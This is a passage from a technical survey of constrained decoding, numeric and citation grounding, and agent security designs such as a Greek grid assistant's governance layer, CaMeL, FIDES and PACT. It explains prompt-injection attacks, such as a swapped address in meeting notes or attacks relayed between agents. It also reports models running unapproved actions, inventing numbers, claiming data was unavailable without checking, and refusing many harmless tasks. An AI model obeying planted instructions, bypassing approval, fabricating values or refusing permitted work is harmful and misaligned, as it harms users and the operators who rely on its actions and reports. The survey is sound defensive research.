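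Sequential Monte Carlo steering, which Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, introduced for language models, works on several drafts at once. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeat three steps until all the drafts are complete:

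1. Extend each draft by one token, using the mask.
2. Multiply each draft's weight by Z, the total probability of the tokens that the mask permitted.
3. Redraw the set of drafts in proportion to their weights, so that promising drafts multiply and poor ones disappear.

With ten drafts in the example, about nine begin with A and one with B. At the second token, each A draft gets a weight of 0.01 and the B draft gets 0.9. The B draft then has 0.9/0.99 of the total weight, again 91%. However, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten drafts begins with B, and then all of them end up as Ax. With 50 drafts, that chance is about 0.5%.

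The second step can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as running unfinished code on a test case. When Loula and colleagues had a small Llama model turn questions into database queries, 55.9% of the queries were right with masking alone and 59.7% with reweighting. The full method, which also checked that each column belonged to the right table, reached 62.0%. Such checks can improve accuracy more than reweighting does. On a task that involved stating a robot's goal in a planning language, the full method raised accuracy from 8.6% to 41.9%, but reweighting alone made no significant difference.

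Both methods do extra work for each output. *GrammarRL* (2026) moves this work to training by adapting the model to the grammar. On three tasks, this improved results by an average of 9.8 points over masking that always picks the most likely permitted token.

### Whether format rules harm reasoning

A model may also reason less well when it has to answer in JSON. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five models on reasoning and classification tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, asking for JSON with a fixed schema reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 76% to 49% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 87% to 23%. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost almost no accuracy.

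These losses came from instructions in the prompt, without any masking. Part of Claude 3 Haiku's loss may come from formatting rather than reasoning, because 60% of its JSON answers to these problems had parsing errors. Tam and colleagues also tested JSON mode, a setting in which the provider's software enforces valid JSON. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answer field before the reasoning field in every response. Each token depends only on the tokens before it, so the reasoning could not affect the answer. A schema that puts the reasoning first would avoid this. On a medical task with 49 possible diagnoses, JSON mode made Gemini 1.5 Flash more accurate, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

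In a reply published the same year, Will Kurt blamed the losses on poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues repeated the three reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts, a newer Llama model and four constrained-decoding programs. On GSM8K, accuracy was 80.1% without constraints and between 81.6% and 83.8% with them. None of the four programs did worse than unconstrained generation on any task.

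Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) proved in *CRANE* that some output formats limit what a model can solve. Suppose the task is to decide whether a route exists between two points in a network, and the grammar accepts only 0 or 1. The model must then find the answer in a single step. A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited kind of computation in one step, and complexity theorists generally believe that this kind of computation cannot solve the problem. The limit no longer applies if the model can write down intermediate steps first. The proof covers grammars with a finite set of answers, so it does not apply to a schema with an open-ended reasoning field.

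The CRANE method applies the grammar only to formulas. The model reasons in plain text, then writes `<<` before a formula to switch the mask on and `>>` after it to switch the mask off. On maths problems with variables in place of numbers, nine models scored between 2 and 10 points higher with CRANE than with free reasoning. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the mask never switches on if the model doesn't write `<<`.

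Newer tests measure the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues gave six open models the same prompts with and without masking. The request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when the model first answered in plain text and then converted its answer. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format.

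One of the three, GPT-5.4 nano, did badly when a grammar enforced a format other than JSON. Its accuracy on maths problems was about 86% when the prompt asked for XML and about 30% when a grammar enforced it. Some of its answer fields contained placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", although the outputs were valid XML.

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) go further and prove that masking cannot reduce the chance of a correct answer, provided the prompt and reasoning stay the same and the grammar permits the answer. Masking divides the answer's probability by Z at each step, and Z is never more than 1. In the example with A and B, the chance of By rises from 9% to 10%. The theorem holds even in this badly distorted case because its baseline is By's 9% share of all freely generated outputs, most of which are invalid, rather than its 91%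 share of the valid ones.

In the proof, an answer in the wrong format is also incorrect. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the right answer is 89000 and the model, without constraints, would write "89,000". If the grammar forbids the comma, the model might write "890000" instead. A person would accept "89,000" and reject "890000", but under Nguyen and colleagues' definition both are wrong, so masking has done no harm.

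In experiments with open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that masking matched or improved accuracy when prompts and formats were the same. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from rules about the answer itself, such as requiring exactly four letters when the task is to join the last letters of four names.

Other work supports the opposite conclusion. Verma's chapter "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request" attributes the format tax to the grammar. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constraints raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but lowered the much larger Hermes 4 405B's from 92.5% to 35% on the first attempt.

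Some of the largest losses occur when the format leaves no room to reason. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on hard maths problems. The model solved 60% in free text and about 51% in JSON mode, a difference that was not statistically significant. When it had to reply with a function call (a structured request to another program), it wrote no reasoning beforehand and solved 10%. Adding a reasoning field before the answer, or formatting the answer in a separate step, gives the model room to reason. The results for GPT-5.4 nano and Hermes show that some combinations of model and grammar can still fail badly, so developers need to test the one they plan to use.

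### Which schemas the software can enforce

The guarantee also depends on whether the automaton matches the schema. Geng and colleagues built JSONSchemaBench from 9,558 schemas, most of them from public software projects, and tested six constrained-decoding engines. The table shows the share of schemas that each engine accepted and complied with in its output.

| Engine | Function calls | Easy GitHub schemas | Hard GitHub schemas |
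|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 90% | 65% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 95% | 75% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% |

The first five rows show results from the same small Llama model, while OpenAI's engine ran with the company's own model. Outlines did badly on hard schemas largely because it often exceeded the 40-second time limit.

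OpenAI's engine accepted only 9% of the hard schemas, but its output complied with all of those. XGrammar accepted 69%, but its output complied with only 41% of the ones it accepted. OpenAI's low figures are less worrying than they look because a developer whose schema is refused knows there is no guarantee, while one whose engine accepts the schema and then ignores part of it may not find out until an invalid output arrives.

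An official set of JSON Schema test cases, sorted into 45 categories, confirmed this difference. XGrammar let through at least one forbidden output in 38 categories, while Guidance did so in one. Guidance more often refused a schema or blocked a valid output. Guidance's lead calls for some caution because Geng and colleagues publish their benchmark through the Guidance project.

Constrained decoding can be faster than unconstrained generation. On function calls, unconstrained generation took 15.4 milliseconds per token, Llamacpp and Outlines took about 30, and Guidance took 6.4. Guidance saves time when the schema allows only one continuation, such as the name of the next field, because it can insert that text without running the model. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to compile each schema. These measurements date from early 2025, and engines have changed since. For example, Park,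 Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) report in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that their method prepares grammars 17.71 times faster than earlier methods.

JSONSchemaBench mainly measures whether outputs fit their schemas. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) also measures whether the values are correct. It cites an earlier test, ExtractBench, in which leading models had to fill in 12,867 fields from 35 PDF documents and had a pass rate of only 4.6%.

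### Labels that must exist

Citation labels suit constrained decoding because the software has a list of the documents it retrieved. If it retrieved six, the grammar can permit only the labels [1] to [6]. Restricting case citations to entries in a database of judgments would likewise stop a legal research tool from citing invented court cases.

The software library citeformer works this way. According to citeformer's *Guarantees*, its developers tested it with a prompt that demanded citations to [7] and [8] when only six sources were available. The model invented labels in every run without the restriction and in none with it. Another 40 runs with several prompts and models also produced no invented labels. The guarantee comes from the mask, which gives unavailable labels a probability of zero, rather than from these runs. For commercial models whose probabilities it cannot change, citeformer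 relies on the provider to enforce a schema.

Masking can make a bad citation harder to spot. Suppose the model gives the nonexistent label [7] a probability of 0.7, [2] a probability of 0.2 and [5] a probability of 0.1. The mask removes [7], which raises the probability of [2] to about 0.67. A reader who looked for source 7 would have found that it doesn't exist, but source 2 does, so the reader has to open it to find out whether it has anything to do with the sentence.

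The risk is greatest when every sentence must have a citation. Under citeformer's strictest setting, the model must cite something even if the search returned only irrelevant passages. This setting also limits each sentence to 240 characters by default, to keep small models from getting stuck, so longer sentences break off mid-clause and are followed by a citation. A grammar that allows sentences without a label avoids the forced citation, but some claims will then have no source. Citeformer uses a separate model to judge whether the source entails the claim, and this model can be wrong.

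### Quotations that software copies

A model that writes out a quotation token by token can change a word. One remedy is a mask that permits only text from the document, but the resulting quotation, though accurate, can contradict the claim it was meant to support. Suppose a model is about to quote a leaflet as saying "The drug is safe in pregnancy", but the leaflet's only sentence starting with "The drug is" reads "The drug is not recommended in pregnancy". After the first three words, the mask permits only "not", and the model has to continue with the leaflet's wording.

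The other remedy is to have the model choose a passage and software copy it. The software can number the sentences of a document, restrict the model to those numbers and insert the text of the sentences it chooses. Software can insert figures from a database in the same way. Anthropic's Citations feature copies quotations this way for its Claude models. According to citeformer's documentation, each block of the answer comes with an index that identifies the source document, and the system cannot return an index for a document that doesn't exist.

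Copying prevents misquotation as long as the software works and has the right text, but the quotation may still be irrelevant or incomplete. A chatbot might tell a tenant, "You can end the lease early at no cost", and quote the lease: "The tenant may end this lease before the end of the term." The quotation is exact, but the next sentence of the lease requires the tenant to pay two months' rent.

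## Numbers that only software may supply: an assistant for the Greek power grid

Software can copy numbers into an answer just as it copies quotations. In the control-room assistant of Mylonas and colleagues, software supplies every number the operator reads, and the language model may only indicate which ones to include.

The assistant answers questions from the people who run Greece's high-voltage grid. It works with a digital twin, a computer model of the grid that takes in real measurements and can simulate events such as the failure of a line. The twin does all the calculations. The language model (Mistral-Nemo, a small open model, in the main tests) chooses which calculation to run and writes the text around the result. Everything the language model produces must pass through ordinary code called the governance layer.

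### From question to answer

Suppose an operator asks, "What was the highest total load on 14 July?" Load means electricity demand. With made-up values, the request goes through these steps:

1. The model replies in JSON with the name of a tool, here the one that retrieves measurements, and its arguments: the data series and the dates. The layer accepts only two kinds of output from the model, a tool request or a final answer.
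2. The layer checks that the tool is on a list of nine permitted tools and that the arguments fit the tool's schema. A request for 31 June would fail here.
3. The tool fetches the measurements, and software reduces them to a summary with the highest and lowest values, percentiles and the share of expected measurements that arrived.
4. Each value in the summary becomes a typed fact, which ties the value to its variable, unit, time and the tool that produced it. The model receives the facts under the labels F1, F2 and so on, and the arguments of the request as P1, P2 and so on.
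5. The model writes its answer with labels in place of numbers: "Demand peaked at F1."
6. The layer replaces the label with the fact. It also adds a Results block that lists each cited fact, and a line that names the tool and its arguments.

| Label | Variable | Value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Total load, maximum | 8,940 MW | 14 July, 13:00 |
| F2 | Total load, minimum | 5,120 MW | 14 July, 05:00 |

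The model receives the values, so it could write "Demand peaked at 8,940 MW" itself. The layer would withhold that answer for breaking the rule, even though the number is right. It would also withhold an answer that cited a nonexistent label. In either case, the software would show the operator its own rendering of the latest summary, so the operator would lose the model's wording but still get the data.

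The system handles gaps in the measurements similarly. If fewer than half of the day's expected values arrive, it replaces the answer with a diagnostic message. If 13 of 24 hourly values arrive, it gives the answer with a warning, although the true peak may lie in one of the missing hours.

Three of the nine tools have side effects. One simulates line failures and the other two start new forecasts. When the model outputs a call to one of these tools, the layer suspends the call and issues a single-use token for that user, session, tool and set of arguments. The token expires after five minutes by default. The call runs only if the operator confirms it in the dashboard, so writing in the chat that a manager has approved it has no effect.

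### Four rules and a log

The assistant has four invariants:

1. Only tools on the list run.
2. No run exceeds its step budget, which is five by default.
3. No action with side effects runs without the operator's approval.
4. The layer renders every number in the answer from tool results or from the arguments of the request.

The layer logs every tool call, blocked request, approval and answer, along with the arguments and raw results. A test program checks each run by rebuilding it from this log and comparing it with the calls listed in the response. The program looks for tools that aren't on the list, counts the calls, and matches each side effect to an earlier approval of the same tool and arguments. It also traces every number to a stored result, an argument or a recorded rendering. A run with missing or contradictory records fails every check.

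The model cannot write to the log, so the log is good evidence about the model. It is weaker evidence about the layer, which writes it. The test would miss a bug that let a call through and omitted it from both the log and the response. Mylonas and colleagues treat the layer as trusted and suggest formally verifying it in future work.

### Perfect compliance and 32 failed tasks

The 118 test tasks included routine questions, requests that need approval, malformed requests, missing data, failing services and attacks. All four invariants held in all 590 runs, but only 553 runs, or 93.7%, completed their task. Two of the researchers reviewed five other answers that the scoring program couldn't judge, and accepted four of them. The remaining 32 runs failed for these reasons:

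| Runs | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| 11 | The model chose the wrong tool or arguments. |
| 7 | It listed the database tables it had searched instead of the ones it had found. |
| 5 | It refused or went off topic when under attack. |
| 3 | It proposed an action for one power line when the operator had asked for two. |
| 3 | It said that data were unavailable without looking. |
| 3 | It produced output that the software couldn't parse. |

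None of these failures broke a rule. The approval rule, for example, requires the operator to approve the action that runs, but that action can differ from the one the operator asked for. If an operator had overlooked the missing power line and clicked "approve", the action would have run without breaking the rule.

Under attack, the model proposed tools outside the permitted list 15 times, and the layer blocked every proposal. The layer also withheld 4 of 331 final answers. Some attacks hid instructions in text that a tool returned. The layer never executes such text, but the text could still influence which permitted tool the model picks. CaMeL, a different design, tracks where an agent's data came from.

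Mylonas and colleagues then ran the tasks three times with each of four open models, for 1,416 runs. The share of completed tasks ranged from 89.8% to 94.1%, and the invariants held in every run. They also held when the researchers made the main model's choices more random, which lowered its rate of correct tool choices from 96.8% to 91.9%.

The clean-run bound for 1,416 runs is 99.79%, but the runs were not independent, because only 87 of the 118 requests had distinct wording and all twelve multi-step tasks used the same sequence of two tools. The layer's checks, which are the same for every model, took about 12 milliseconds of a two-second response.

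### Removing the layer

Two further experiments separated the model's contribution from the layer's. The first used the same model and tools without the layer. The second kept the layer but replaced the model with a simple program that had a fixed vocabulary. Each version ran all 118 tasks three times.

| | Full system | Model without layer | Layer without model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unapproved side effect | 0 | 45 | 0 |
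| Answers with only supported numbers | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 | 199 of 199 |
| Routine tasks with the right tool | 180 of 186 | 177 of 186 | 144 of 186 |
| Routine tasks completed | 172 of 186 | 88 of 186 | 144 of 186 |

Without the layer, all 45 runs that required approval went ahead unapproved, and every number was supported in only 39% of answers. The model still chose the right tool almost as often as with the layer. It failed 98 routine tasks, and 94 of those answers contained unsupported numbers. In another 30 runs, it made up values for missing data. The program that replaced the model broke no rules and completed 77% of the routine tasks, so the model's advantage was understanding requests outside a fixed vocabulary.

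This comparison overstates what the ban on literal numbers achieves, because removing the layer removed several safeguards at once. The model received up to 12,000 characters of raw output per tool result instead of a short summary. It had no labels to cite, and it was prompted to answer directly. Nothing checked its tool requests or its final text.

Mylonas and colleagues therefore switched off the summaries and the output check separately, keeping the labels and the other controls. They used the 44 tasks with the most numerical work, again running each task three times. The table gives counts out of 132 runs.

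| Summaries | Output check | Drafts that cited numbers only by label | Drafts with unsupported numbers | Delivered answers with only supported numbers | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 130 | 1 | 132 | 119 |
| Off | On | 72 | 9 | 132 | 113 |
| On | Off | 130 | 1 | 131 | 120 |
| Off | Off | 72 | 9 | 123 | 106 |

With both safeguards off, unsupported numbers reached the operator in 9 of 132 runs, or 7%. With no layer at all, they appeared in about half of the routine runs. The labels and the remaining controls probably account for much of the difference, although the two sets of tasks are not identical and no experiment removed only the labels.

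The output check is stricter than a grounding rule. Without summaries, it withheld 60 drafts, of which only 9 contained unsupported numbers. The other 51 would count as false alarms if it were judged as a grounding check. They did little harm because the software replaced each withheld draft with its own rendering. Switching the check on without summaries even raised completed tasks from 106 to 113.

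### Marking numbers instead of withholding them

Another way to treat a doubtful number is to display it without a mark of approval. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes this for statistics such as the World Bank's. The model is meant to write each number with the identifier of a database record. The display software looks up the record and marks the number as verified if the two match. Numbers without an identifier appear unmarked, and numbers that don't match their record get a warning. Because the display software adds the mark, the model can't fake one by writing "verified" in its text.

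A stated policy determines what counts as a match. The World Bank's figure for Philippine economic growth in 2024 is 5.7%. If a model writes 6%, the number passes under a policy that allows rounding to whole numbers and fails under one that requires an exact match. The Greek assistant doesn't need such a policy because its model never supplies the value.

PCN guarantees that every marked number matches a record, but the answer can contain unmarked numbers that are wrong. Readers have to notice the missing mark, and if the model often leaves out identifiers, even correct numbers will look doubtful. The comparison covers only the value and its unit. If the model writes that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.7% but attaches the identifier of the Philippine record, the number passes because that record contains the same value.

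### Right number, wrong question

The Greek assistant can make a similar mistake. In five of the eleven runs with a wrong tool or argument, the model retrieved a similar series instead of the one the operator had asked for. In one run it fetched the forecast of generation instead of the day-ahead forecast of total load, and in another it fetched solar power instead of wind. Five other runs had the wrong date or hour, and one returned the wrong number of notifications. Every number in these answers came from the digital twin, so the fourth invariant held.

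An attentive operator could catch these mistakes, because the answer shows each value with its variable and time, and names the tool and arguments. It is unknown whether operators under time pressure do so, and Mylonas and colleagues plan to test this in a simulated control room. They also plan to list easily confused sources, so that the layer asks the operator a question before retrieving one of them.

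Stronger models make this kind of mistake too. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI agents on 540 questions about company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. One question was how many shares of the video game company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which a filing lists as the holding of a single firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

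Zhu and colleagues checked separately whether each number matched its source and whether it referred to the right entity, concept, period, unit and scope.

| Agent | Matched the source | Matched the source but had the wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 14.9% |

Depending on the agent, 68% to 82% of failing claims had numbers with the wrong meaning, or 54% to 72% if correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs is excluded. The scoring was automatic, but a financial analyst who reviewed a sample found the same error in 131 of 152 failing claims. Questions about groups of firms were the hardest, although the test included only nine such groups. About 91% of the numbers in those answers matched a source, but fewer than half also had the right meaning.

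Typed facts, in which software attaches the unit to the value, would prevent some of these errors. Claude Opus 5.5 reported $542 as $0.54 million because it read a column in dollars as thousands of dollars, and an attached unit would have avoided this. Typed facts would not have stopped GPT-6 Astra from choosing the wrong firm's holding.

The language model also still writes the text around the numbers. The Greek assistant could write "Demand peaked at F1, well within safe limits" when the grid was close to overload. The layer would insert the correct peak and leave the false reassurance in place. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) describes a similar assistant for factories that make light sensors. It takes all its results from tool calls, but its language model may still phrase an answer badly.

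### Telling a model not to invent numbers

It would be simpler to tell the model not to make up numbers. *PEN-STACK* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) compared this instruction with a set of tools for genome writing, which means inserting long pieces of DNA, such as whole genes, at chosen places in the genome. The study gave each of three models 40 planning goals. Each plan needed six quantities that only a tool could compute, for a total of 240 per model. These included a safety score for the site, the number of unintended sites the edit might affect, and a location in the genome.

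| Model | Invented, ordinary prompt | Invented, told not to | Invented, with tools | Resolved by tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 237 (98.8%) | 0 | 0 | 81% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, 120 billion parameters | 240 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 233 (97.1%) | 5 | 0 | 27% |

Many of the invented numbers looked plausible. Claude Haiku gave at least seven different genes the same writability score (a measure of how suitable a site is) of 0.78, the same safety score of 0.82 and the same two unintended sites. Other invented numbers were impossible, such as Qwen's position of 205 million for an edit on chromosome 14, which is only about 107 million DNA letters long.

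The ordinary prompt told the models to fill in all six fields, so the rates near 100% partly reflect the models following that instruction. A clear instruction not to invent numbers eliminated almost all invented numbers. On two of the three models, this instruction did as well as the tools by this measure.

However, the two models that invented nothing under this instruction also supplied none of the six quantities. With tools, the models could supply some of them, though the tools as shipped could return numbers for only four. "Resolved" means that a tool returned either a number or an explicit statement that the quantity is unknown. Nemotron obtained numbers for 59% of the quantities, Claude Haiku for 54% and Qwen for 20%. The smallest model followed the rule mostly by omitting quantities. Each model also answered two or three goals without calling a tool, and these answers passed because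 they contained no numbers.

The evidence for the two methods also differs. Ali and colleagues calculate that zero inventions in 240 quantities is compatible with an invention rate of up to 1.58%. But the quantities came from only 40 plans, and by the clean-run bound, 40 clean plans are compatible with about 7% of plans containing an invention. With Qwen, 5 of 40 plans contained one. The differences between the three models were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that small models respond worse to the instruction, only that success with one model doesn't guarantee success with another.

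The Greek experiments also show that a model may follow an instruction much less often when its input changes. With the output check off, the model had only a prompt instruction to cite numbers by label. It followed this instruction in 130 of 132 drafts when it received summaries, but in only 72 when it received raw measurements. The instruction was the same in both cases, and a developer who had tested it only with summaries would have expected almost perfect compliance.

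PEN-STACK enforces its rule through the data type of its results. Each result contains a value, its origin and the conditions under which the tool applies. Ordinary code can't change these fields after the tool returns them. A generated design counts as a candidate, and any attempt to present it as an established claim causes an error. If a question is outside a tool's scope, the result lists the answer as unknown.

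Ali and colleagues document gaps in this protection. A program that can run arbitrary Python code can get around it, and results sent to another program over the web arrive as ordinary data that anyone can edit. The data type also doesn't control what an agent writes in free text. The evidence there is that no model invented a number in the 40 goals. The Greek layer is stricter here because it searches the final text for literal numbers.

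### Accurate tools

A record of a number's origin shows which tool produced it, but not how good that tool is. One of PEN-STACK's tools predicts how strongly an inserted gene will be expressed. On chromosomes that Ali and colleagues had kept out of training, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.57 with measured values, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. That result required detailed data about the exact insertion site. With the kind of data the service uses by default, the correlation was only about 0.16. The tool still returns a prediction in that case, but flags it as not validated.

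Another PEN-STACK score ranked the site of *BMI1*, a gene that can drive leukaemia, above 99.9% of the genome as a place to insert DNA. Ali and colleagues responded by listing eight sites known to be dangerous and lowering their ranking, but this can't identify dangerous sites that nobody has documented.

The Greek digital twin also makes simplifications. To simulate a given hour, it divides the country's measured demand equally among the 20 points in its model where customers draw power. Real demand is uneven, so the simulation could miss a voltage problem near a large city or report one that doesn't exist. The layer would reproduce either error exactly, with the correct time and source.

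## Tracking where an agent's data came from: the CaMeL design

The Greek assistant records which tool supplied each number. That isn't enough for an agent that handles email, because the same tool can return text from a colleague, an advertiser and a criminal. The user wants the agent to read all of these messages without following instructions in any of them. The invariant is that the agent may use text from an untrusted source in its work, but that text must not determine what the agent does or where it sends private data.

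Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in an email, web page or document that an agent will read. It can work because the planted text reaches the model in the same stream of tokens as the user's request, and models can't reliably distinguish the two.

One defence is to train another model to spot planted instructions. Willison argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that even a 99% detection rate is too low for security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich instead built CaMeL, which enforces the rule in software around the model (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025).

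### Sending Bob a document

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A planning model, which sees the request but not the notes, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
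3. When the program needs a fact from the notes, the interpreter gives them to a separate reading model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, and the planning model never sees it.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

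In simplified form, the program might be:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = read("Bob's email address", notes)
title = read("document Bob asked for", notes)
document = get_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose someone with access to the notes has replaced Bob's address with their own. The program stays the same, because the planning model wrote it without seeing the notes, but its last line would send the document to the wrong person. Willison's earlier design from 2023, which also separates planning from reading, has this weakness.

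CaMeL's labels are meant to stop the email from going to the false address. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. The policy for sending email might require that the recipient either come from a trusted source or already have permission to read the document. The false address meets neither condition, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

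The same policy would block an email to Bob's real address if he did not yet have permission to read the document, even though the user wants him to have it. It would also let some errors through. If someone changed the title in the notes to that of another document Bob may read, the email would pass the check and he would get the wrong document.

Untrusted text can also determine which of the actions already in the program runs. If the user asks the agent to email Bob's deputy when the notes show that Bob is on leave, the content of the notes determines who gets the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and doesn't count it as a violation, because the user's request allowed both actions. The paper also points to a known flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which can leave a value labelled as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined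 it.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

AgentDojo is a public test that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the workplace chat service Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks, plus planted instructions meant to divert the agent. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks and completes a comparable share of tasks. Later tests confirmed the security but found a larger drop in task completion for many models.

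Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent passes work to specialized agents, each protected by CaMeL. They ran 949 attacks per model in each setup. They set no security policies, so the results measure the effect of separating planning from reading, not the effect of the policy checks.

| Model | Successful attacks, without CaMeL | Successful attacks, with CaMeL | Tasks completed, without CaMeL | Tasks completed, with CaMeL |
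|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Stronger models lost fewer tasks when run with CaMeL. Claude Fable 5's figures are low because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have recognized the setting as a security test. On the other 45, CaMeL reduced the model's completion rate only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

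GPT-5.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that strong models no longer need CaMeL, because AgentDojo's attacks do not change, and in a large public competition, attackers who adapted found successful attacks on every leading model tested.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model has to write its program before it has seen any data. CaMeL can take only the steps in that program, so it can't add one when a file contains something unexpected, as an ordinary agent can.

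The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all passed from one agent to another. The coordinating agent put text from a tool into its instructions to a second agent, whose planning model treated that text as part of a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded after this change, but completion rates fell further, to 66.0% for GPT-5.5 and 24.7% for GPT-4.1.

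### FIDES and the spread of labels

Some requests, such as "Do the tasks in Anna's email," can't be planned in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model decide on each step after seeing the results of the last one.

Every value in FIDES has a trust label and a list of permitted readers. A value made from several others is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and only people allowed to read all of them can read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla can read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev can read another, only Ben and Carla can read a summary of both.

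Software can't tell exactly which parts of the input a language model used, so FIDES gives the model's output the combined labels of everything in the conversation. After the model has read one untrusted email, everything it writes counts as untrusted, including a payment request unrelated to the email. FIDES delays this by replacing untrusted text with variable names, which the planning model can pass to tools or to a reading model. The planning model may read a variable's contents, but the policy then blocks later actions that require trust.

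A policy can make an exception for answers that contain very little information. For example, the planning model might send the reading model a question about whether an email contains a meeting request, with constrained decoding used to limit the answer to yes or no. A single yes or no can't contain a planted instruction, although an attacker could still cause the wrong answer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

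| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with labels and policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The second row shows how much performance drops when labels spread and nothing hides untrusted text. Travel avoided this drop because the policy lets many of its tools act on untrusted text as long as no private data leaks. FIDES recovered part of the loss in the other three areas. Many of the remaining failures in banking came from tasks where the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The policy blocks these tasks by design, because it can't distinguish a bill that the user wants to pay from a planted one.

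Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. These counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored, such as attacks that changed the text of an answer but not the agent's actions. The labels also had an advantage they wouldn't have in real use, because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company has to guess which fields an attacker will use.

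One banking task asked the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, so the model had only trusted details such as amounts and dates. It guessed that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without opening the description. This completed the task and broke no rule.

### A separate rule for each argument

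Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to her boss. The web page has to determine the text of the email but must not determine the recipient. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a system built around this difference. PACT has a contract for each tool, which assigns a role to every argument. Recipients and web addresses are targets, for example, while message texts are content. Other roles cover commands, passwords, the selection of objects and settings that change a tool's behaviour. Each role has a minimum level of trust.

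Every value has a set of origins O, a trust level τ and a set B of obligations, which are checks that it still has to pass. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their records:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

When an agent combines two values, the result keeps all the origins and obligations of both and takes the lower of their trust levels. From highest to lowest, the levels are trusted constants, the user, tool outputs and external content. If the email combines the user's greeting with a summary of the web page, its origins are the user and the page, and its trust level is external. PACT accepts the combined text as the email's content but would reject it as a recipient.

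Under this rule, copying or summarizing a value can't raise its trust level. Only an approved procedure can, for one kind of argument at a time, and the value's original sources stay on record. In a controlled test, security fell from 100% to 80% when Fan and colleagues stopped tracking origins from one step to the next.

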